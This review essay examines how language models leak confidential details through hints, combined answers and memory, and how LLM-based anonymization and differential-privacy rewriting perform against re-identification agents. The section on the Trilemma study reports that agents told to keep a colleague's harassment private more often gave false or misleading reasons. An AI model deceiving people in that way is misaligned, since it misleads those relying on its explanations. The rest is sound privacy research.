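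Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a different word. With Llama, detection of the real secret fell to chance, and the reader detected the decoy 71% of the time. The method helped less with Opus and DeepSeek and hardly at all with Sonnet. In 75 decoy trials, the reader named the real secret 12 times and the decoy nine times but never both, which Holtzman and West take as a sign that a story leans toward one concept at a time. That would help protect a client who can be identified only by a combination of details. But the evidence is thin, because even if naming the secret and naming the decoy were unrelated, there would be no overlap about one time in five.

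### Reading a hint and avoiding one

In 14 of 30 trials, one copy of Opus read a story and named the word that another copy had tried to keep out of it. This suggests that Opus knew enough to recognize its own hints but didn't use that knowledge while writing. The stricter instruction supports this interpretation, since a model can avoid the themes connected with a word only if it knows what they are. The ordinary instruction seems not to have made Opus use the knowledge at all, because readers chose its stories correctly 78% of the time whether or not the prompt told it to keep the word secret.

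But the reader had an easier job than the writer. It knew that the text concealed a word, had no other task, and could make 20 attempts. It still failed in 16 of the 30 trials with Opus and in 29 of the 30 with GPT-5.4, so a model that checked its drafts this way would have approved most of them. A stronger reader can also find hints that the writer's own check misses. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, while DeepSeek itself did so 78% of the time. Holtzman and West did not test whether a model can repair its draft after reading it as a stranger would.

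A secret word also differs from a confidential client. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, had already found that irrelevant content in a prompt influences what models write, even when no secret is involved. They called this semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. *Guilt by Association* (2026) adds that the effect barely changes when the prompt attaches the concept to someone other than the person the model is asked about, so the leakage depends mainly on the concept being in the prompt.

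An indirect identifier depends on that connection. If the veterinarian's assistant writes a story with horses in it, the reader has no reason to think that its client treats horses. If it writes that "one local practitioner" trained in Utrecht, the reader learns something about a person. An echo can still confirm a reader's suspicion. Holtzman and West illustrate this with a financial assistant whose company is secretly short of capital and whose report on another subject keeps using phrases about running out of money. The example is not one of their results. Their experiment shows that models fail to keep a theme out of their writing, which is weak evidence that they would also leak facts about a client.

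### Agents that check for names

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested a situation closer to the client's. It simulated a company in which AI agents divide up tasks on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told friends in private messages that they would not work with a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment. Their agents could read these messages. One of the two women had to work with Bob. The agents negotiated in a channel he could read, and another agent pressed them for reasons.

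The agents' standard instructions were not to reveal or hint at anything private. Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 41 (29%) still gave Bob or the pairing with him as the reason. Typically, the agent wrote that the pairing on that task was a hard constraint. Everyone in the channel knew that Bob was assigned to the task, so mentioning "the pairing" identified him as clearly as naming him.

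Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that disclosed the secret. At the start, the agents usually reasoned correctly about what to keep private. But in their last check before posting, they tended to look for explicit names and overlook the indirect identifier. One agent noted that its message "does not name any incident, does not name Bob" and concluded that confidentiality was intact.

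Clearer instructions greatly reduced disclosure, from 71% with no mention of confidentiality to 29% with the standard instruction and 1% with a strong and specific one. But the 1% covers only messages that state the reason outright. An agent that declined Bob's task "for personal reasons" would not have counted, although a reader might easily guess the real reason. The agents also became less honest when told to keep the secret. The share that gave no false or misleading reason fell from 38% without a confidentiality instruction to about 20% with either instruction. These results come from one invented scenario, so the rates may not carry over to other secrets.

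*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a scoring rule that covers hints. For a financial adviser, the rule counts disclosing a specific client's details as a "clear breach", and using client information in a way that could identify an unnamed client as a "partial deviation". That ranking may understate the harm of hints, because leaving out a client's name doesn't protect them if everyone can still identify them.

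Models also recognize sensitive information more reliably when asked about it than when carrying out a task. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), a model classed private details as sensitive 98.0% of the time but leaked some in 33.1% of cases when it had to act. Its reasoning often dealt only with completing the task. The model could recognize each of these details as private on its own, so the gap may well be wider for details that are sensitive only in combination.

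A model that checks only its final answer does not check everything a user may see. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey et al., 2025) found that a model's visible reasoning often contains the secret even when its answer withholds it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) found that a secret can shape a model's ordinary answers to unrelated requests, even if the model refuses every direct request for it. Some of these traces are not in the meaning of the text, so a model rereading its answer for hints would not find them.

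### Answers that are harmless one at a time

Answers that each pass every check may still give the secret away when combined. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios around this problem. Several agents each hold one table of a company's data. In one example, one table matches customer numbers to names, another lists what each customer bought, and a third covers insurance claims. By combining an answer from each agent, a questioner can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The harmless scenarios also require combining several answers, but the result is not sensitive.

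Patil and colleagues compared six ways for the agents to decide whether to answer. In the simplest, an agent reasons step by step about its own data. In others, it also knows which combination is sensitive and what the questioner has asked before. In a more elaborate method, the agent estimates what the questioner has already learned and is trying to find out. In the last two, either one agent votes several times or all the agents share their histories and vote, and a single vote against answering is enough to refuse.

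The first figure in each cell is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to get the secret. The second is the percentage of harmless ones in which the questioner succeeded. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| The same, knowing the sensitive combination | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
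| The same, also knowing earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Votes by all agents | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The first row overstates how well Qwen and Gemini protected the secret. The questioner succeeded in 68.9% of both the harmless and the sensitive scenarios with Qwen, and in 65.9% of both with Gemini. Neither model showed any sign of telling the two kinds apart, so the 31% and 34% of sensitive scenarios that they "blocked" were probably mostly ordinary failures to pass on the right data. GPT-5 did distinguish them, without knowing which combination mattered. It kept the secret in 70.5% of the sensitive scenarios but failed in only 36.4% of the harmless ones.

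Giving GPT-5 the combination and the earlier questions raised its score to 92.1%, but the same information did not help Qwen and Gemini much. The explicit instruction to consider what the questioner knew raised Qwen to 88.8% and Gemini to 96.6%. It also made both models refuse more harmless requests, which lowered their success on those requests by 12 or 13 percentage points.

Patil and colleagues compare the methods by averaging the two figures, so an agent that either refuses everything or answers everything scores 50%. The best score in the study was 79.8%, from votes by all agents with Gemini. With Qwen, repeated votes by one agent scored slightly higher than votes by all agents, as did the list and the history with GPT-5. These leads are less than a percentage point, too small to mean much in 119 scenarios.

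The questioner received a correct plan of whom to ask for what, so the figures approximate the worst case. A real attacker would first have to discover which facts to combine. But the agents had help too, because in every method except the first they knew which combination was sensitive. For the veterinarian, this would mean an instruction that horses, Utrecht and the cello must never all be revealed. An agent with that instruction only has to track which of the three have been revealed. An assistant that knows only that her identity is confidential has to discover the combination itself, and nobody can list every combination for it when a neighbor may already know one of the facts.

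Even a well-timed refusal can reveal information. Suppose the assistant has told someone that the vet treats horses and studied in Utrecht, and the person then starts guessing which instrument she plays. If the assistant says no to the flute and the piano but declines to comment on the cello, it has revealed that she plays the cello. To avoid this, it has to refuse all questions about instruments, even those it could answer truthfully without harm. A method that judges each answer by whether it completes the identifying combination of facts will tend to answer the harmless questions and refuse only the revealing one.

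### When the model combines the details itself

An assistant with a long memory can also infer a sensitive fact from separate conversations without anyone trying to obtain it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 sets of conversations in which a sensitive fact about the user follows from the whole set but not from any single conversation. In one example, the user's next payment belongs to a schedule with an uninformative name, and another conversation shows that the name refers to a repayment plan for overdue rent. The user later asks for a message about changing the payment date, which doesn't need to mention the plan.

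Even with a short instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need, Qwen3.5-9B stated the complete fact in 22.9% of cases when it was given all the earlier conversations. When each of six memory systems selected what to pass on, the rate was between 5.9% and 13.9%. A case counted only if the answer linked the user to the service, place and date in at least two of three attempts, so these rates exclude partial hints.

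A stronger privacy instruction, which warned about combining records, reduced the rate from 11.1% to 5.9% with one memory system but only from 13.9% to 13.2% with another. A separate model that reviewed each answer before release reduced the rates to 0.3% and zero, respectively. The reviewer was told what the task permitted, so it again did not have to work out what was sensitive. The models in this study had at most 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond better to a warning alone.

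Yang and colleagues also replaced the names and customer codes that linked records about the same person. In 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. The individual facts had not changed, so much of the risk had come from the links between them.

A reviewer can be designed to look for such links. The one in *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) receives a record of what the recipient has already seen and decides whether the next detail would complete an inappropriate disclosure. But it can judge only the details that reach it, and finding those details may be harder than judging them. Ogundoyin and Ikram's *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) presents a filter that first detects protected information in messages between agents and then decides whether the recipient may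 have it. The filter reduced unauthorized disclosures from 96.7% to 29.25%, and 95.5% of the remaining ones occurred because it had not detected the information.

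## Can models remove what they recognize without ruining the text?

Someone who edits the complaint about the veterinarian before release has an advantage over an assistant answering questions about her, because the text is finished. The editor can try to identify her from it, revise it and try again before anyone else reads it. Language models can automate this process, and most current methods for rewriting sensitive text build on it.

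### Guess, rewrite, repeat

*Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called adversarial anonymization. The user lists the attributes to hide. One model, the attacker, guesses each of them from the text and explains which words led to the guess. A second model, the rewriter, uses the guesses and explanations to remove or generalize those words. The attacker then reads only the new version and guesses again. The loop ends when the attacker can no longer infer any listed attribute, or after a fixed number of rounds.

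Suppose the veterinarian wants to post this sentence under a pseudonym, and her list contains sex, occupation and places she has lived:

> After my finals in Utrecht I came home to treat horses, and my husband hides upstairs when I practice the cello.

In the first round, the attacker guesses that the writer is a woman ("my husband") and a vet ("treat horses") who once lived in Utrecht. The rewriter changes the sentence to "After my finals abroad I came home to work with animals, and my partner hides upstairs when I practice the cello." In the second round, the attacker can no longer infer the city or the sex, but still guesses that the writer is a vet, because the writer passed finals and then worked with animals. The rewriter shortens that part to "I came home to work", and the loop ends. The cello remains in the text because the list did not include hobbies.

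Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 profiles of real Reddit users, with GPT-4 in both roles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labeled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure, Microsoft's commercial tool, had masked them. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4 was also the final judge of texts it had helped revise.

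GPT-4 protected people better when it rewrote the comments twice with the attacker's guesses than when it rewrote them five times without them. A model that can tell which details are revealing thus uses that ability much better when it has to guess before rewriting.

The edited text still revealed mostly coarse information. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred the right country 46.1% of the time but the right city only 1.3% of the time. After Azure's masking, it inferred the right city 24.6% of the time. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone who discusses shades of lipstick is a woman, and no edit can prevent such guesses without changing the topic.

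Fifty participants also preferred the rewritten texts to the masked ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the rewritten texts 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure. But the rating for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of protection to 0.67 after three.

### A judge of usefulness

Nothing in the loop protects details that a later reader needs. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) introduces RUPTA, a method that adds a utility judge. An attacker first makes a fixed number of guesses at the protected information, such as the subject's name. Allowing more guesses makes the test stricter. As long as one guess is right, the rewriter works only on privacy. Once all the guesses are wrong, the utility judge rates how well the text still serves one chosen purpose, and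 the rewriter tries to improve that rating without making the subject identifiable again.

In their experiments, the text's purpose was to classify people by occupation. On celebrity biographies, RUPTA with GPT-4 protected people about as well as the original loop. An attacker identified the subject 52.7% of the time after RUPTA and 52.9% after the original loop, but a classifier got the occupation right for 96.0% of the texts after RUPTA and 92.0% after the original loop. On Reddit comments, privacy was again almost equal, but the difference in classifier accuracy was larger. Accuracy was 58.5% on the unedited comments, 35.7% after RUPTA and 21.3% after the original loop.

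More than half of the celebrities remained identifiable, so protection was still rather weak despite the gain in usefulness. The chosen purpose can also conflict directly with privacy. In the earlier calculation for a region of a million adults, the veterinarian's job supplied more than half of the information needed to single her out, and a judge that rewards keeping the occupation would discourage removing it.

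### Steering the attacker to a false answer

The rewriter in the original loop must generalize and not invent, so it may change "my husband" to "my partner" but not to "my wife". *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) drops that restriction. The user or the program picks a false value for each attribute, such as a low income for someone with a middle income, and the rewriter adds hints that point to it. The loop stops when the attacker guesses wrong, which took 1.3 rounds on average, compared with 1.9 for the original method.

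On 525 artificial Reddit conversations, this reduced the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, while the original loop reduced it only to 43.2%. The attacker was Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, which also rewrote the texts for the 7.2% result. When other models did the rewriting, the attacker's accuracy was between 13.5% and 15.4%, still far below the original loop's 43.2%.

The judge of text quality marked the texts down because it counted the planted hints as hallucinations. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants them there. This is a fair defense for a pseudonymous post, but not for a medical record or a court ruling, where a false fact can harm someone. The attacker's low score may also depend on it not knowing that hints were planted. Duong and colleagues found a similar dependence when they told an attacker that an editor had swapped words revealing a patient's sex.

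### Checking whether an edit is worth its cost

The original loop works best with a strong model, but most people can use one only by sending it the unprotected text over the internet. Running the loop on a small model at home or in the hospital avoids this, but Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Twice before You Leap* that doing so ruins the text. A small attacker model keeps reporting imaginary or trivial leaks, which they call ghost leaks, and the rewriter deletes more and more in response until only a bland summary remains.

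Duan and colleagues describe each edit in economic terms, as the utility lost divided by the reduction in the attacker's success. Late in the loop, edits gain almost no privacy but still damage the text, so this ratio rises sharply. Their method, RLAA, adds an arbitrator between the attacker and the rewriter. The arbitrator rates every claimed leak as high, medium, low or invalid and passes on only those that justify an edit. If none do, the loop ends. The method relies on small models being better at checking a claim than at producing one.

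They ran the method on Llama 3 8B, which needs only about four gigabytes of graphics memory when compressed, and attacked the rewritten texts with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. On the artificial Reddit conversations, the attacker's success fell from 44.4% to 19.5% with the plain loop and to 21.3% with RLAA. The utility score, which is 1 for an untouched text, was 0.73 with the plain loop and 0.88 with RLAA. RLAA therefore left the attacker's success slightly less than two percentage points higher, but lost less than half as much utility. On real posts in which people mention their health, RLAA did better than the plain loop on both measures, and the attacker's success was 11.4% instead of 15.9%. In the same comparison on the artificial conversations, only 35% of the texts rewritten by IncogniText were free of unsupported information.

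Three human annotators checked 200 of the arbitrator's decisions. With Llama, the arbitrator accepted 95% of the leaks they considered genuine, but about four in ten of the items it accepted were false alarms, so it still permits a good deal of needless editing. It also can't add leaks the attacker missed, such as the cello if the small attacker never notices that it matters.

### AURA

The weak point of all these methods is their fixed list of attributes, as Krčo and colleagues showed by giving the original loop only part of the list it needed. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) addresses this weakness with AURA, a method that uses a real attack to decide what belongs on the list.

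A search agent first tries to identify the person in the original text and records which details matched the web pages it found. Another model turns these details into general categories, such as research area, software used or career stage, and adds them to the eight standard attributes of Staab and colleagues. If the agent had found the veterinarian through a concert program, the list would include musical activities. Meanwhile, a model summarizes what would be valuable to someone analyzing the interview, such as the person's opinions, working habits and experiences.

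AURA then runs the original loop for up to five rounds with the longer list. It compares the rewritten text with the original and masks every passage that the loop changed, leaving the rest of the person's words exactly as they were. A model then fills the gaps, starting from the loop's wording and trying to restore as much harmless detail as it can. It produces four complete sets of replacements.

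To choose among the four versions, AURA attacks each one again and rates how much it still reveals and how much useful content it has lost. It also checks whether five kinds of detail are too specific. For example, "teaches cooking classes at a local Italian supermarket chain" is too specific, "works in a service industry" is too vague, and "works in food education and catering" is about right. AURA discards versions that are too specific in more than two of the five, then picks the remaining version that reveals the least, using usefulness only to break ties.

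Li and colleagues tested the method on 53 of Anthropic's 1,250 published interviews. They had first attacked all 1,250, trying to identify the interviewees, and kept those where they could verify a match to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three search agents then attacked each edited version. The table shows how many of the 53 people each agent identified. "Longer list" means the eight standard attributes plus those the initial attack found.

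| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity masking (Presidio) | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Original loop, GPT-4.1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, longer list, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
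| AURA, longer list, Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
| AURA, longer list, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The last column counts pairs of facts, one about who the person is and one about how they use AI. It is a demanding measure because a pair survives only if a model can still recover both facts from the edited text. In one pair, the person is a health services researcher and refuses to hand over the analytical work they value. In the GPT-4.1 version with the longer list, 96.4% of the facts about AI use survived, but only 70.3% of those about the person did. Most of the loss was therefore in personal background, which is also what identifies people. This would affect a researcher who wants to know how opinions differ between professions, but might not affect one who only wants the opinions.

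With the same eight attributes and model, AURA and the original loop protected people about equally well, but AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the information. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 12.7 points, so the true advantage could be tiny. In one example, AURA changes someone who runs a prepared-food business and teaches cooking workshops into a caterer who teaches "cooking sessions". In the original loop's version, the person works "in services" and teaches classes related to "my field".

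The longer list gave better protection. Across the three agents, identifications with GPT-4.1 fell from 32 to 10 out of 159 attempts. With the two Qwen models they fell less, from 18 to 11 and from 20 to 11. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the initial attack for the Qwen versions, so none of the three test agents influenced what was hidden.

Asking a chatbot to anonymize a text in a single rewrite is risky. The detailed instructions listed the kinds of detail to replace and required the rest to stay as intact as possible. The model followed them, but the agents identified about twice as many people as after the brief instructions. However, reviewers found false information in half of the 16 passages they checked from the brief version, compared with 13% of 122 passages from AURA.

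All these counts come from only 53 interviews, so the true rates are uncertain. Seven identifications are compatible with a true rate of 5.5% to 25.3%, and zero with a rate of up to 6.7%. The Qwen models can run on a publisher's own computers, but the initial attack sends searches based on the unprotected interview to an outside search engine. RLAA avoids this.

### Rewriting with a mathematical guarantee

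None of these methods can prove that a text is safe. Differential privacy can prove a narrower claim, that the probability of a randomized method producing any given output changes by at most a factor of e^ε when one input is swapped for another. A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 1, seeing the output can change the odds between two possible inputs by a factor of at most 2.7.

For text, the inputs are often single words. The method replaces each word at random, favoring words that fit, and guarantees that a reader cannot be sure what the original word was. *DP-MLM* (2024) chooses replacements with a BERT-like language model that takes the surrounding text into account.

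A differential privacy guarantee for each word is much weaker than one for a person. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the word-level guarantee covers only texts of the same length, and that the total ε for a text of n words can reach nε. The Yelp-length texts in one test set of *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) average 209 words, so an ε of 1 per word can add up to more than 200 for the document. Keeping the total at 1 would limit each word to an ε of about 0.005, which would make the replacements almost random.

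Li and colleagues applied DP-MLM to the same 53 interviews. The second column of the table gives e^ε, the factor by which the odds between two candidate words may change.

| ε per word | Permitted factor | People identified, range over three agents | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 30 | 10¹³ | 0–2 | 14.1% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2–9 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 3–13 | 55.2% |
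| 140 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ | 4–10 | 59.3% |

At ε = 10, the interviews were gibberish, and the formal guarantee is weak even at that setting. At ε values high enough to make the text readable, the permitted factor was so large that the guarantee was meaningless in practice, and the agents identified people again. Compared with every setting that kept at least half of the information, AURA with the longer list kept more and had fewer identifications in total. The random replacements also changed facts, such as turning a health services researcher into a "clinical care professional" at ε = 140.

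Applying the guarantee to a whole passage instead of single words does not obviously help. Frikha and colleagues tested DP-BART-PR+, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of the text and generates a new version from it. At ε = 1,000, the attacker's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 27.8%, but hardly any of the original wording remained. At ε = 2,500, the text was nearly unchanged, but the attacker's accuracy was still 62.5%.

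An attacker can also try to reverse the replacements. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that recovered original words with a success rate 46.4% above that of the best earlier attack, at ε = 4 on a standard collection of short film reviews. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which limits how much the output helps an attacker guess but does not ensure that guesses fail.

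### What careless removal costs

Tools can also delete information that identifies no one. In hospital records, this may be a test result or part of a patient's history. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 wrong deletions by each of several tools. A physician and a computer scientist judged whether each deletion had changed something clinically relevant. The tools targeted direct identifiers, such as names and addresses.

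In referral letters to arthritis specialists, 18% of Llama 3.3's wrong deletions were clinically relevant, compared with 4% for the older tool Deidentify and 3% for ClinicalBERT combined with Presidio. In American discharge summaries, the figures were 50% for Llama, 53% for ClinicalBERT and 89% for Deidentify. Physicians rated between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of the relevant changes as serious.

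On the letters, Llama had the highest share of relevant words among its mistakes, but it wrongly removed only about 2,400 words, compared with 18,500 for Deidentify and 29,600 for the combination. Multiplying these totals by the shares gives roughly 430 relevant losses for Llama and a little over 800 for each of the others, so Llama did less harm overall. On the discharge summaries, the same calculation gives about 25,000 for Llama, close to Deidentify's 28,000 and well above the 8,700 for ClinicalBERT, which had the advantage of being trained on the same collection.

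Removing indirect identifiers would probably damage the text more, since a diagnosis or an accident can both help identify the patient and be the reason for sharing the note. This damage is also hard to measure automatically. One existing measure compares the diagnosis codes that a model predicts before and after editing. Its scores had almost no correlation with the experts' judgments on the summaries and a negative correlation on the letters. Aghakasiri and colleagues' replacement, which queries a language model about each short passage, had a correlation of 0.78 on the letters but only 0.40 on the summaries.

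Language models are increasingly the readers of anonymized text. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced entities in the questions of 11 standard tests with numbered placeholders and gave the altered questions to five models from 2024. Most scores fell by a few percentage points, but on a test that requires finding answers in supplied documents, GPT-4o mini dropped from 0.80 to 0.32. On a test of common misconceptions, four of the five models improved to varying degrees, perhaps because the names had triggered false associations, while GPT-4o mini slipped from 0.61 to 0.60.

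Much of this loss came from masking that protected nobody. In a question about eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location codes, and the model then chose the wrong answer. The study therefore measures the effect of indiscriminate masking better than it measures the unavoidable loss from careful anonymization. It did not test rewriting.

The form of the replacement also affects how well a model can reason about the text. On a test of reasoning over long stories, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each person or place had its own consistent placeholder, 0.58 with general labels such as "city", and 0.52 when one marker replaced everything. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no difference. Consistent placeholders let a model follow who did what, but they also help an attacker by keeping all the facts about one person together.

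### Is passing today's attack enough?

The main objection to all the rewriting methods is that a text that withstands an attack by one model may fail against a better one. Staab and colleagues, Duan and colleagues, and AURA's developers all concede this. AURA's developers report that Gemini 3 Flash identified nobody in the interviews that AURA had edited with GPT-4.1, but that GPT-5.4-mini identified six people in the same texts. None of the agents in that test is among the strongest models available now, and none had the kind of private knowledge that an interviewee's colleague would have.

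Defenders of these methods reply that no method can guarantee protection against every attacker without destroying the text, and that the law does not require such a guarantee. Staab and colleagues cite a US definition of personal information based on whether someone's identity can be "reasonably inferred", and argue that an attack by a capable model measures this more directly than a count of masked words. Yang and colleagues consider an experimental guarantee more feasible than a formal one. The European and British tests described earlier also depend on what an attacker is reasonably likely to achieve.

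The reply is sound, and the differential privacy results support it, since a formal guarantee loose enough to leave the text readable did not stop the agents. But it justifies relying on a measurement only if the measurement is good. The legal standard concerns likely attackers, so a test with one small or outdated model doesn't show whether a text meets it. A low average risk isn't enough either. If the other 1,197 interviews in Anthropic's collection were safe, the seven identifications would be less than 0.6% of the total, but those seven people would be fully exposed.

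How much the objection matters also depends on how the text is shared. A hospital that lends notes to researchers under contract can repeat the attack whenever a stronger model appears and take the notes back if it succeeds. Someone who posts a transcript on the open web cannot take it back, so they have to remove more detail to guard against future attackers.
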